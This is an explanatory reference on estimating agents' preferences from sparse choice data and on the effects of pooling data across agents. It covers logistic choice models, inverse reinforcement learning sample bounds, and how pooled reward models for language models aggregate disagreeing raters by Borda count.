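# Inferring preferences from little data per agent, and what pooling data across agents does

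## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour, and to pool agents?

Preference inference means estimating what an agent wants from a record of what it did. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and the record may hold purchases, routes, lever presses or choices between two answers. Economists call the approach revealed preference. The textbook chapter *Estimating Demand* gives the underlying assumption for the simplest case, which is that a person who picks A when she could have had B values A more than B. Computer scientists who work with sequences of actions call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes the two traditions as similar in spirit.

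Most agents leave records of only a few choices, which many different preferences could explain. Analysts therefore often combine the records of many agents, which statisticians call pooling. There are several ways to pool, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same agent.

The problem comes up in at least four fields. Transport planners and marketers use past choices to predict how people would respond to a new price or product. Roboticists record a skilled person and infer what that person was aiming for. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a helicopter project in which an expert operator's flights revealed preferences over 24 features. Animals cannot answer questionnaires, so researchers must infer their motives from behaviour, and *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) offers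 a method intended partly for animal experiments. Developers of language models ask people to pick the better of two answers, fit a reward model to the picks, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Rewards and noisy choices

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent could do or get, and the number is higher for what the agent likes more. Writing down a separate number for every possibility is rarely practical. Analysts usually build the number from measurable features of the option, such as its price or its duration:

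R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_d φ_d

Each φ is a feature, and its reward weight w measures how much the agent cares about that feature. Once the analyst has chosen the features, learning an agent's preferences means learning the d weights.

A commuter chooses every morning between a train and a bus. The train is 20 minutes faster and costs 2 dollars more. If each minute saved adds 0.1 to her reward and each dollar spent subtracts 0.5, the train's reward advantage is 20 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Because she faces the same two options each day, we can learn about this total from her choices, but not about how much she values time and money separately. One weight per commuter is therefore enough, and we define it as w, the reward of the train minus the reward of the bus.

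A commuter with w = 1 prefers the train, but she will not take it every day. Some mornings she is early, or it is raining at the station end. The logistic choice model allows for this by turning the reward advantage into a probability:

P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

The formula gives a 73% chance that she takes the train when w = 1, 88% when w = 2, and 27% when w = −1. When w = 0, she is indifferent and takes the train half the time. For any other pair of options, the difference between their rewards replaces w. When applied to comparisons, this is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the usual way to model people's choices between language-model answers.

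Agents differ in how erratic they are, which can be expressed by multiplying w by a scale μ. As μ approaches zero, the agent chooses at random, and as μ grows, the agent almost always takes the better option. But only the product μ × w affects the choices, so a commuter with w = 1 and μ = 2 behaves exactly like one with w = 2 and μ = 1. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and μ and w are not separately identifiable. The usual remedy, which the formula adopts, is to set μ to 1, although the lecture slides of the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* warn that a quantity can exist without being identifiable. A large estimated weight may therefore reflect a strong preference or just a consistent chooser.

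The randomness can also be explained in two ways. Daniel McFadden, the economist who brought these models into transport planning, recalls in Access Magazine that he started from a population with mixed tastes. Each person picks what suits them best, prices and travel times set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and the choice probability is the share of people on one side of it. The other explanation is that a single person wavers from day to day. Repeated choices by the same person can distinguish the two explanations, but no amount of data can do so if each person chooses only once between the same two options.

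McFadden tested his version before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened in San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers and forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. By his own account, the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. An accurate forecast for a population is therefore weak evidence that the weights behind it are right, and even weaker evidence that any one person's weights are right.

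### From choices back to weights

The logistic formula gives the probabilities of choices from the weights, and inference uses observed choices to estimate the weights. Suppose a commuter took the train on 7 of 10 mornings. For any candidate value of w, the formula gives a train probability p, and the probability of her exact sequence of choices is p⁷ × (1 − p)³. This probability is called the likelihood of w. It is 0.0010 for w = 0, 0.0022 for w = 1 and 0.0007 for w = 2. All three are small because any particular sequence of ten choices is improbable, but inference depends on their relative sizes.

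Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weight that makes the recorded choices most probable. In this example, that weight makes the formula's train probability equal the observed 70%, so w = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In general, the estimate is the log odds, which is the logarithm of the number of train mornings divided by the number of bus mornings.

A likelihood is not the probability that a weight is correct. It measures how well a weight accounts for the data, and several weights can do so about equally well: the likelihood of w = 1 is within 3% of the maximum here. (How wide this range gets with few observations is the subject of the next section.)

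### When actions have later consequences

A choice between a train and a bus can be treated as self-contained, but many actions also change which situations the agent will face later. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from actions of this kind. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave an early formal treatment of IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

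Suppose a commuter who goes in by train must also come home by train. On half of evenings the operator cancels the train home, which lowers her reward by 3. The train's morning advantage is still w = 1, but its long-run advantage is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the logistic formula now gives a 38% probability that she takes the train. An analyst who looked only at the mornings would conclude that she prefers the bus ride, but one who also knew the cancellation rate and how much a cancellation lowers her reward would recover w = 1 from the same behaviour.

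This is how the environment enters the inference. The standard description of an environment, a Markov decision process, lists the possible situations (states), the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Given a reward function, one can compute for every state s and action a the long-run value Q(s, a): the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, in one of their two models, then apply the logistic idea to long-run values instead of immediate rewards:

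P(a in s) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

The constant c plays the same role as μ above. The data are now demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of these probabilities along each demonstration. This approach requires a lot of computation because the analyst must recompute the long-run values for every candidate reward function.

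The formula is more a convenience than a finding about how agents decide. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call it "rather awkward and hard to justify", and in their other model they replace it with an assumption about how far the agent's behaviour is likely to fall short of the best possible.

Inferring the reward can be more useful than copying the behaviour, because the reward can still apply after a change in the environment makes the old behaviour useless as a guide. If the train operator cuts cancellations to one evening in ten, the commuter's long-run advantage rises to 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, and the model predicts that she will take the train 67% of the time. A prediction based only on her past record would still be 38%. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that even slight changes in an environment can make a learned policy (a rule for acting in each situation) unusable while the reward function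 still applies. Rolland and colleagues give an example from finance, where predicting the effects of a tax on transactions requires knowing what investors want from trading, not just how they trade now.

### Three ways to estimate many agents

Now let there be three commuters, each with ten recorded mornings. Ada took the train nine times, Bea seven times and Carl twice.

| Commuter | Train mornings out of 10 | Estimated w, separate estimation | Estimated w, complete pooling | Estimated w, partial pooling |
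|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 2.20 | 0.41 | between 2.20 and m |
| Bea | 7 | 0.85 | 0.41 | between 0.85 and m |
| Carl | 2 | −1.39 | 0.41 | between −1.39 and m |

Separate estimation uses each commuter's own ten mornings and nothing else. Many textbooks call it "no pooling".

Complete pooling fits a single weight to all thirty mornings. Eighteen of them were train mornings, so the weight is ln(18/12), or 0.41, and the model assigns everyone a train probability of 60%.

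Under partial pooling, each commuter has their own weight, but the analyst treats the weights as draws from a population distribution with mean m and between-agent variance τ². The analyst uses everyone's data to estimate m, τ² and the individual weights together. Each commuter's estimate then falls between m and the estimate from that commuter's data alone. How far it moves toward m depends on how much data that commuter has and how much commuters differ.

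Gelman and Hill's chapter *Multilevel linear models* describes complete pooling as a hard constraint that gives every group the same value, and partial pooling as a soft constraint that pulls the values towards a common mean. Partial pooling becomes complete pooling as τ² shrinks to zero, and separate estimation as τ² grows without bound. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, applies all three approaches to repeated yes/no trials. One of its partial-pooling versions gives the log odds a normal distribution across the population, which is the same model as in the commuter example.

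### What differs between the records, and what stays fixed

"Pooling" also covers different kinds of data. The three commuters are agents with different rewards in one environment. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) studies a similar case with several driving behaviours. Its algorithm alternates between sorting demonstrations into clusters and inferring one reward function per cluster, and was tried on a grid world and on simulated robot cars. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related method by Choi and Kim, which can use reward functions already learned to estimate the reward behind a new demonstration. With such methods, analysts aim to use each agent's data to learn about the others while still telling the agents apart.

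Other researchers pool agents who share one reward but act in different environments. The commuter in the earlier example had a w of 1, made up of 0.1 per minute and 0.5 per dollar, but an analyst could not recover those two weights separately from her choices. Suppose a second commuter with identical tastes lives in a city where the train also saves 20 minutes but costs an extra 4 dollars instead of 2, and she takes it half the time, so her w is 0. The two commuters together give two equations, 20a − 2b = 1 and 20a − 4b = 0, whose only solution is a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Rolland and colleagues prove a result of this type for IRL. For two agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors, they derive the exact condition on the environments under which the agents' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. The result assumes that the analyst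 knows each agent's behaviour exactly, so it does not address scarce data. It also requires the two agents to have the same reward, which is a strong assumption for people.

A third body of work follows one agent over several tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into a personal part that never changes and a task part that the learner knows. A driver's personal part might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the task part might be a reward for parking the car. If the learner may choose the tasks, it can narrow down the personal part by binary search. With a commuter, the learner would add a known surcharge or rebate to the train fare, see which option she takes, and halve the range of possible weights each time. This assumes that the agent always takes the better option. An agent who chooses according to the logistic model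 would sometimes take the worse one, and the search would then keep the wrong half of the range.

*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (2017) drops the assumption that the task part is known. In its model, a person has a baseline reward, and the reward for each task is drawn from a distribution that depends on that baseline. This is partial pooling across tasks instead of agents. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf likewise use a single statistical framework for several agents attempting one task and for one agent attempting several. In either case, the analyst has to decide which part of the reward to hold fixed across records, and that decision is far easier to defend when the records come from one driver on two days than when they come from two drivers on the same road.

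## Why can one agent's data be too few to estimate its reward?

In a conjoint survey, respondents see hypothetical products that differ in price, brand and other attributes, and choose the one they like best. *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, a textbook chapter on marketing statistics by Allenby and Rossi, reports that respondents often tire after 15 to 20 answers. Purchase histories are also short, and more than 20 purchases is unusual in all but a few product categories. *Hierarchical Bayes Models* (Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch, 2005) describes the typical marketing data set as having many respondents or households but just a few observations of each, often too few to infer what a particular respondent prefers. Retailers probably record more today, but better records help little with products people seldom buy, such as mattresses or cars.

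Each observation also carries little information. According to Allenby and Rossi, individuals most often buy zero units of a product, and next most often buy one. An analyst therefore usually has to estimate many weights from yes-or-no observations. A survey with five attributes at four levels each needs 15 weights, three for each attribute, because one level serves as the reference. A respondent who gives up after 15 to 20 answers has supplied roughly one answer per weight.

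### Noise in the choices

The commuter with w = 1 takes the train on 73% of mornings in the long run, but a short record can look quite different. The logistic formula makes it possible to calculate how different. If she took the train on k of n mornings, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ(w) = k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

As w rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of this curve is k − np. The slope is zero where p = k/n, which gives the log-odds estimate from the previous section. The slope itself falls at the rate n p(1 − p), which measures how sharply the curve bends at its peak. A sharp bend means that weights slightly away from the estimate fit noticeably worse. Large-sample theory turns the bend into a sampling variance, which is how much the estimate would vary if the analyst recorded the same commuter again:

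v = 1 / (n p(1 − p))

The square root of v is the standard error. For w = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.197, and the formula gives these values:

| Mornings recorded | Sampling variance v | Standard error | Where about 95% of estimates would fall | The same range as a train probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 40% to 92% |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.23 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 64% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051 | 0.07 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 70% to 76% |

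With ten mornings, the analyst cannot be sure which option she prefers. There is a 10% chance that she takes the train on five mornings or fewer, which would make the estimate zero or negative. Halving the standard error takes four times as many mornings. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 510 mornings, or roughly two years of working days, and her tastes may well change in that time.

The same formula shows how easily chance could explain the differences between the three commuters in the previous section. Ada's and Bea's estimates differ by 1.35, with a standard error of 1.26, so two commuters with identical tastes could easily have produced that gap. Ada's and Carl's differ by 3.58, with a standard error of 1.32, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Ten observations per agent can therefore distinguish agents with opposite tastes, but not agents whose tastes differ only in degree.

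Precision also depends on how strong the agent's preference is. The variance v is smallest for an indifferent commuter, at 4/n, and rises to 9.5/n for a commuter with w = 2 and 57/n for one with w = 4. Someone who almost always takes the train seldom chooses otherwise, so her choices give little information about how strongly she prefers it. Uncertainty about w hardly affects predictions of her choice the next morning, since w = 4 and w = 6 both imply a train probability above 98%, but it greatly affects predictions of her response to a fare increase that lowers the train's reward by 4. After the increase, she would take the train half the time if w = 4 and 88% of the time if w = 6.

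### When there is no finite estimate

The formula for v is a large-sample approximation, and it fails when n is very small. In five mornings, a commuter with w = 1 takes the train every time with probability 0.731⁵, or 20.9%, and the bus every time with probability 0.1%. About 21% of five-morning records therefore contain five identical choices. The maximum-likelihood estimate of w is then plus infinity if every choice was the train, log(5/0), and minus infinity if every choice was the bus, log(0/5).

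After five train mornings the likelihood is p⁵, which is 0.03 at w = 0, 0.53 at w = 2 and 0.97 at w = 5, and it keeps rising with w without ever reaching a peak. The five choices therefore set no upper limit on w, though they are evidence against low values, because any weight below about 0.2 would make such a run less than 5% likely.

A stronger preference makes an infinite estimate more likely. A commuter with w = 2 makes five identical choices 53% of the time and ten identical choices 28% of the time. An analyst who discards agents with infinite estimates therefore disproportionately removes those with the clearest preferences.

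With several weights, the estimate can fail even when the agent's choices are not identical. It fails whenever some combination of weights correctly predicts every recorded choice, which statisticians call separation. Scaling up those weights always makes every recorded choice more probable, so the likelihood again has no peak. Separation becomes more common as d grows relative to n, because each additional weight gives the model another way to fit the choices perfectly.

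Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, showed that when the number of observations n and the number of weights d are both large, a finite estimate almost certainly exists if d/n is below a threshold and almost certainly does not if d/n is above it. If the choices are unrelated to the features and both answers are equally common, the threshold is 1/2, or two observations per weight. (The information theorist Thomas Cover had already obtained this special case.) The threshold is lower when one answer is more common, falling to 0.255, or almost four observations per weight, when that answer has probability 0.9. It also falls as the features predict the choices better, and it approaches zero for an agent whose choices are perfectly predictable. In simulations with 4,000 observations, Candès and Sur found that the change occurred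 very close to the predicted threshold.

The theorem assumes independent observations, a correct logistic model and features that follow a normal distribution. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to elliptical feature distributions, which are a wider family, and to other models of yes/no answers. Neither version covers survey attributes that are either present or absent.

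A 20-answer survey is not large either, but Cover's counting argument gives exact probabilities at any size if answers are random and the feature differences are not specially aligned. With 20 comparisons, the chance that no finite estimate exists is 1% for 5 weights, 18% for 8, 50% for 10, 82% for 12 and 99% for 15. Fitting each respondent separately by maximum likelihood is therefore close to hopeless in the 15-weight survey described above. Each answer provides somewhat more information when people choose among three or more products, but not enough to change the scale of the problem.

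An estimate starts to exist at two observations per weight, but just past that point it can still be badly wrong. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) discusses other statisticians' corrections for logistic estimates with many weights. Those corrections apply only where a finite estimate exists, so they cannot fix the worst cases, the records without one. Analysts can always get a finite answer by penalising large weights, but for a separated record, the size of that answer depends heavily on the penalty they choose.

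### Situations the agent never faces

A long record can also be uninformative if it covers too narrow a range of choices. An agent's choices carry information only about the differences between options that the agent faced. The commuter's train always saved 20 minutes and cost 2 dollars more, so her choices did not reveal her separate weights for minutes and dollars.

A small variation in fares helps only a little. Suppose she values a minute at 0.1 and a dollar at 0.5, as before, and the analyst records 100 mornings. The train costs an extra 2 dollars on half of them and an extra 2.50 on the other half. The analyst can estimate her total advantage on each kind of morning with a standard error of about 0.3. But the dollar weight is the difference between those two totals divided by the 50-cent difference in fares, so its standard error is 0.88, which is larger than the weight itself. If the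 extra cost on the second half of the mornings were 4 dollars instead, the standard error would be 0.21. Both records contain 100 choices, but the second has about 17 times as much information about her dollar weight.

In sequential problems, an agent's choices determine which situations its data covers, so noisier choices cover more situations but reveal less about its preference in each. Suppose a driver passes ten junctions on each trip and turns left or right at each, with every turn leading to different streets. If she takes her preferred turn 99% of the time, she drives the same route on 90% of trips. Twenty trips would show very reliably which way she turns at those ten junctions and almost nothing about the rest of the city. If she takes her preferred turn 73% of the time, she completes her favourite route only about once in 23 trips. Twenty trips would then cover many more junctions,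 but with just one or two turns at most of them, and more than a quarter of those turns would go against her preference.

Consistency also affects what the analyst can learn at a single junction. If the analyst knows the agent's consistency, μ, the sampling variance of w becomes 1/(n μ² p(1 − p)), where p is the choice probability at the advantage μ × w. For w = 1 and 100 choices, the standard error is 1.0 when μ = 0.2, because the choices are close to coin flips. It drops to 0.23 at μ = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.15 near μ = 2.4, where the agent takes the better option 92% of the time. At μ = 10, a single choice is enough to show which option the agent prefers. But all 100 choices are the same in more than 99% of records, so there is usually no finite estimate of how strong the preference is.

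Thin coverage also makes it harder to learn how the environment works. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study an analyst who has a fixed set of recordings and cannot experiment. The number of recordings their method needs is proportional to 1/d_min, where d_min is the probability of the rarest pair of situation and action that the recorded behaviour ever produces. If that pair occurs in one recording in 1,000 instead of one in 10, the guarantee requires 100 times as many recordings. No number of recordings is enough to learn about pairs that the behaviour never produces, so the method has to allow for a range of possibilities.

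### When the environment is also uncertain

In the previous section, an analyst could recover the commuter's preference for the train only by knowing that the operator cancelled half of the evening services. Suppose the analyst instead estimates that rate from ten evenings. Its standard error is 0.16, and because a cancellation lowers her reward by 3, this adds an error of about 0.47 to the estimate of w. The noise in ten of her morning choices contributes 0.65, and the two together give 0.81. (The calculation assumes that she herself knows the true rate.)

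That example has one decision and one unknown rate. An environment with many states has an unknown set of probabilities for every action in every state. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves a lower bound on the data an analyst needs to find just one reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. The amount grows at least in proportion to S log S, where S is the number of states. The proof covers problems with two actions, in which the reward depends only on the state and the better action beats the other by a fixed margin.

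Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more demanding goal. Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, they ask the analyst to estimate the whole set of rewards under which the agent's behaviour is optimal. If the environment works in the same way at every step, there are problems in which any method that meets their accuracy guarantee needs, on average, at least this many samples:

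(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

- S is the number of states and A is the number of actions available in each.
- H is the number of decisions in one run, such as the junctions on one trip.
- ε is the permitted error. With rewards between −1 and 1, every reward in the true set must lie within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa, in every state and for every action.
- δ is the permitted probability of missing that accuracy.

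The theorem requires at least 9 states (S), 2 actions (A) and 12 decisions (H), and a failure probability (δ) of at most 1/32. With 12 decisions, two actions, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 3%, the bound is about 2,100 samples for 10 states, 6,500 for 20 and 122,000 for 100. Halving the permitted error multiplies each number by four. If the environment can behave differently at each step, the factor H² becomes H³ and the leading constant halves, which raises the figure for 20 states to about 39,000.

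These numbers count trials of the environment, not demonstrations. In each trial, the analyst picks a state and an action and observes which state follows. The theorem assumes that the analyst already knows exactly how the agent behaves in every state. One of the hard cases in the proof shows why so many trials are necessary. In it, every action in a state is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad outcome, except for one action that the agent does not take, which leads to the good outcome slightly more often. A reward that strongly favoured the good outcome would make that action the best one, which contradicts the agent's behaviour. The analyst therefore has to find the exceptional action before ruling such rewards out, and must repeat the search in every state.

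In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues analyse how many observations are needed to learn the agent's behaviour. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, one observation per state is enough, so 20 states require 20 observations. If it sometimes alternates between equally good actions, the analyst has to observe the rarer ones too. For 20 states and the same failure probability, at least about 170 observations are needed if every action the agent uses has a probability of at least 10%, and at least about 1,700 if the minimum is 1%. Without a minimum, no finite number of observations is enough.

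Those counts are low partly because the theorem assumes the agent never makes a mistake, so observing an action once proves that it is optimal. Under the logistic choice model, one observation is not proof, and the analyst has to estimate choice frequencies, with the standard errors given earlier. The theorem also assumes the analyst can observe the agent in any chosen state. A survey designer can come close to this, but an analyst who has only a commuter's travel records cannot.

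The bound is pessimistic in other respects. It describes the worst environments that Metelli and colleagues could construct, and an ordinary one may need far fewer samples. But the bound cannot be raised much for those worst cases, because a simple method that tries every action in every state equally often needs the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors.

### Asking for less than the whole set

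Many real problems have far too many states to visit each one, so analysts usually describe states by a small number of features. Lazzati and colleagues prove that features alone do not help an analyst who wants the whole set of rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. To apply their argument to the commuter, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of morning, defined by weather, day and so on, that a single weight w describes her preference for the train on all of them, and that she never makes a mistake. If she takes the train on every kind of morning, any w of zero or more fits. If she takes the bus on just one kind, only w = 0 fits, because only someone indifferent would use both. One unobserved kind of morning could therefore change the conclusion, so the analyst has to observe all 1,000. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same minimum for agents who fall short of the best possible behaviour by an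 amount within known limits.

The difficulty comes from treating a reward as either compatible with the behaviour or not. Lazzati and colleagues, extending two conference papers from 2024, propose a graded score instead. A candidate reward's score is the highest total an agent could achieve under it minus the total the observed agent achieves. Their example is someone who eats a muffin when cake is also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is strictly wrong, because it makes the cake the better choice, but it scores only 0.01, whereas a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 1. The analyst accepts every reward whose score is below a chosen threshold.

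With this goal, the single unchecked morning matters less, because one rare bus trip barely changes the commuter's average reward. For a candidate reward fixed in advance, the analyst averages the total reward over the recorded demonstrations, and the error of that average shrinks with the square root of their number. The number of runs needed to learn about a small environment keeps the same form as before, roughly H³SA/ε² × (S + ln(1/δ)). If d known features describe both the rewards and the transitions linearly, the number becomes roughly H⁵d/ε² × (d + ln(1/δ)). This doesn't depend on S, so an environment with a million states needs no more runs than one with a thousand if both have the same d and H.

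To save data, the analyst accepts some rewards that are slightly wrong and relies on a linear description of the environment, a strong assumption that may not hold. The amount of data needed also grows faster with the number of decisions, as H⁵ instead of H³, so the older approach could still need less data for long tasks with few states.

### Errors that more data would cure

Recording the same agent in the same surroundings forever would solve only some of these problems. Sampling variance would shrink to zero, and the infinite estimates would disappear for any agent that sometimes chooses against its preference. The driver who often takes the wrong turn would eventually reach every junction, which would close the gaps in coverage, but the gaps would remain for a driver who never departs from her routine.

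Lazzati and colleagues point out that the reward would also remain ambiguous, because infinitely many rewards can explain an expert's behaviour no matter how many demonstrations the analyst has. If someone always eats the muffin, even a thousand choices don't show whether they prefer cake or soup. Ten mornings at a different fare would reveal more about the commuter's dollar weight than another ten years at the fare she has always paid.

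## What happens when everyone's data are treated as one agent's?

Complete pooling provides enough data for a precise estimate. A thousand commuters with ten recorded mornings each provide 10,000 observations, and by the formula from the previous section, a single weight fitted to all of them has a standard error of about 0.02. If the commuters all have the same weight, the estimate will be very close to it. If their weights differ, the estimate is just as precise, but it can be far from the average of their weights and may describe none of them.

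### Strong preferences count for too little

Suppose half of the commuters have w = 3 and the other half have w = −1, so the mean weight is 1. The first group takes the train on 95.3% of mornings and the second on 26.9%, which makes 61.1% overall. Complete pooling picks the weight that reproduces this overall share, ln(0.611/0.389), or 0.45. In other populations even the sign can be wrong:

| Population | Mean weight | Overall share of train mornings | Pooled weight |
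|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with w = 3, 50% with w = −1 | 1.0 | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| 30% with w = 6, 70% with w = −1 | 1.1 | 48.8% | −0.05 |
| 30% with w = 60, 70% with w = −1 | 17.3 | 48.8% | −0.05 |

This happens because choice probabilities level off as weights grow. Raising a commuter's weight from 3 to 6 doubles the strength of her preference, but her train share can't exceed 100%, so it only rises from 95.3% to 99.8%. In the last row, the minority's weight is ten times larger than in the row above, but the pooled weight hardly changes.

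*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes how opposite tastes can cancel out. If one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, a reward learned from their pooled data rates the two answers about equally and suits neither user.

When weights are spread symmetrically around their mean, the pooled weight has the same sign as the mean but is closer to zero. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², the pooled weight is about m/√(1 + πτ²/8), using an approximation by the physicist David MacKay. This is 0.62 when m = 1 and τ² = 4. The pooled weight and the mean can have opposite signs only if the distribution is asymmetric, typically because a minority with strong preferences opposes a majority with mild ones.

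Complete pooling also gives each observation equal weight, so agents with longer records affect the estimate more. If the commuters with w = 3 had thirty recorded mornings each and the others had ten, the pooled weight in the first row would be 1.28 instead of 0.45.

### A mixed population does not choose like one agent

With a single pair of options, some weight will always reproduce the overall share, but that weight can mispredict the share when conditions change. If every commuter in the first population loses 0.5 of reward per dollar, a 4-dollar surcharge on the train lowers everyone's weight by 2, to 1 or −3, and the overall train share falls from 61% to 39%. An analyst who subtracted 2 from the pooled weight of 0.45 would predict 18%.

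The analyst could fit the model to data from both fares instead. The fitted model would match both shares, but its dollar weight would be 0.23, less than half the true 0.5. At a third fare, with an 8-dollar surcharge, it would predict a share of 21%, while the true share is 14%. No single logistic chooser matches all three shares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for comparisons, some mixtures of Bradley–Terry choosers likewise cannot be represented by any single Bradley–Terry model.

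### Ranking many options

A reward model for language-model answers has to combine people's comparisons into a single ranking of many options, even when people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In an election, this amounts to giving a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot.

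This follows from the calculation in the previous section, where the likelihood peaked when the predicted number of train mornings equalled the actual number. With many options, the same condition applies to each one, so at the best fit every option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted chance of beating every alternative, so the option with the higher average win rate must have the higher fitted reward.

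*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but the early versions assumed that one Bradley–Terry model had generated all the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the ranking result to cases with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as who is choosing.

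The result assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each option. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if the reward is instead a weighted sum of features, as in most of this reference, there are populations in which everyone prefers one answer to another and the fitted reward still ranks them the wrong way round. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit every comparison, and ranking a unanimous pair wrongly can improve the fit to the rest.

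Shirali and colleagues show how Borda count can depart from average reward, using three equally common types of reader who compare summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

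The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types A and C each pick it over the short summary 73.1% of the time, and type B does so 4.7% of the time, which averages to 50.3%. By symmetry, it also averages 50.3% against the long summary.

In the pooled fit, the medium summary's reward is only 0.013 higher than the others', and an analyst would need roughly 100,000 comparisons for its 50.3% win rate to be two standard errors above a tie. If type C valued the medium summary at 0.9 instead of 1, the order would reverse. The example proves that the two rankings can disagree, but the near-tie is probably the more important result. Types A and B each value their favourite 3 points above the medium summary, and the pooled reward shows almost no trace of this.

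Shirali and colleagues also tested length preferences on a real language model, Llama-3-8B. They labelled about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers with the choices of three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and mid-length texts. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A second model, trained on labels that all three types agreed on, reached 93.9%. Training on these labels works because the odds of unanimous agreement depend on the sum of the three rewards. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points even with directly opposed tastes, but real tastes are much more complex than a preference for a certain length.

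Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a case where raters disagreed because they had different instructions. In a public data set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The harmlessness model preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4% and the pooled model for 25.1%. The pooled model was also slightly less accurate than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness (68.2% against 72.6%). These results show that an unrecorded difference between raters can have serious effects. They are weaker evidence against Borda count specifically, because any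 single score has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

### The ranking depends on the alternatives shown

Borda count measures how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative, so it depends on how often each alternative comes up. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types compare three answers. Type A's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and type B's are 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average reward.

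In direct comparisons, the second answer beats the first 50.2% of the time. But the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52.0% of the time. This is because type A clearly prefers the third answer to the second, and type B's preference for the second, however strong, can't raise its win rate above 100%. If the first two answers are sampled equally often, the top-ranked answer switches from the second to the first when the third answer's share of the sample rises above about 3.7%, even with unlimited data.

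The pooled ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When the three answers are equally common, the first has the highest Borda count, but if everyone's consistency is halved, the second does. Noisier choices have probabilities nearer to 50%, where the logistic curve is almost straight, so the pooled ranking moves closer to the ranking by average reward.

If everyone had the same reward function, the Borda ranking would match it whatever the mix of alternatives. The ranking therefore depends on the mix only because people disagree, and this affects systems that sample alternatives for convenience. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often produces many near-copies of one answer. Each copy adds to that answer's share of the comparisons and can change how unrelated answers rank. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours,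 but the analyst has to decide what counts as close.

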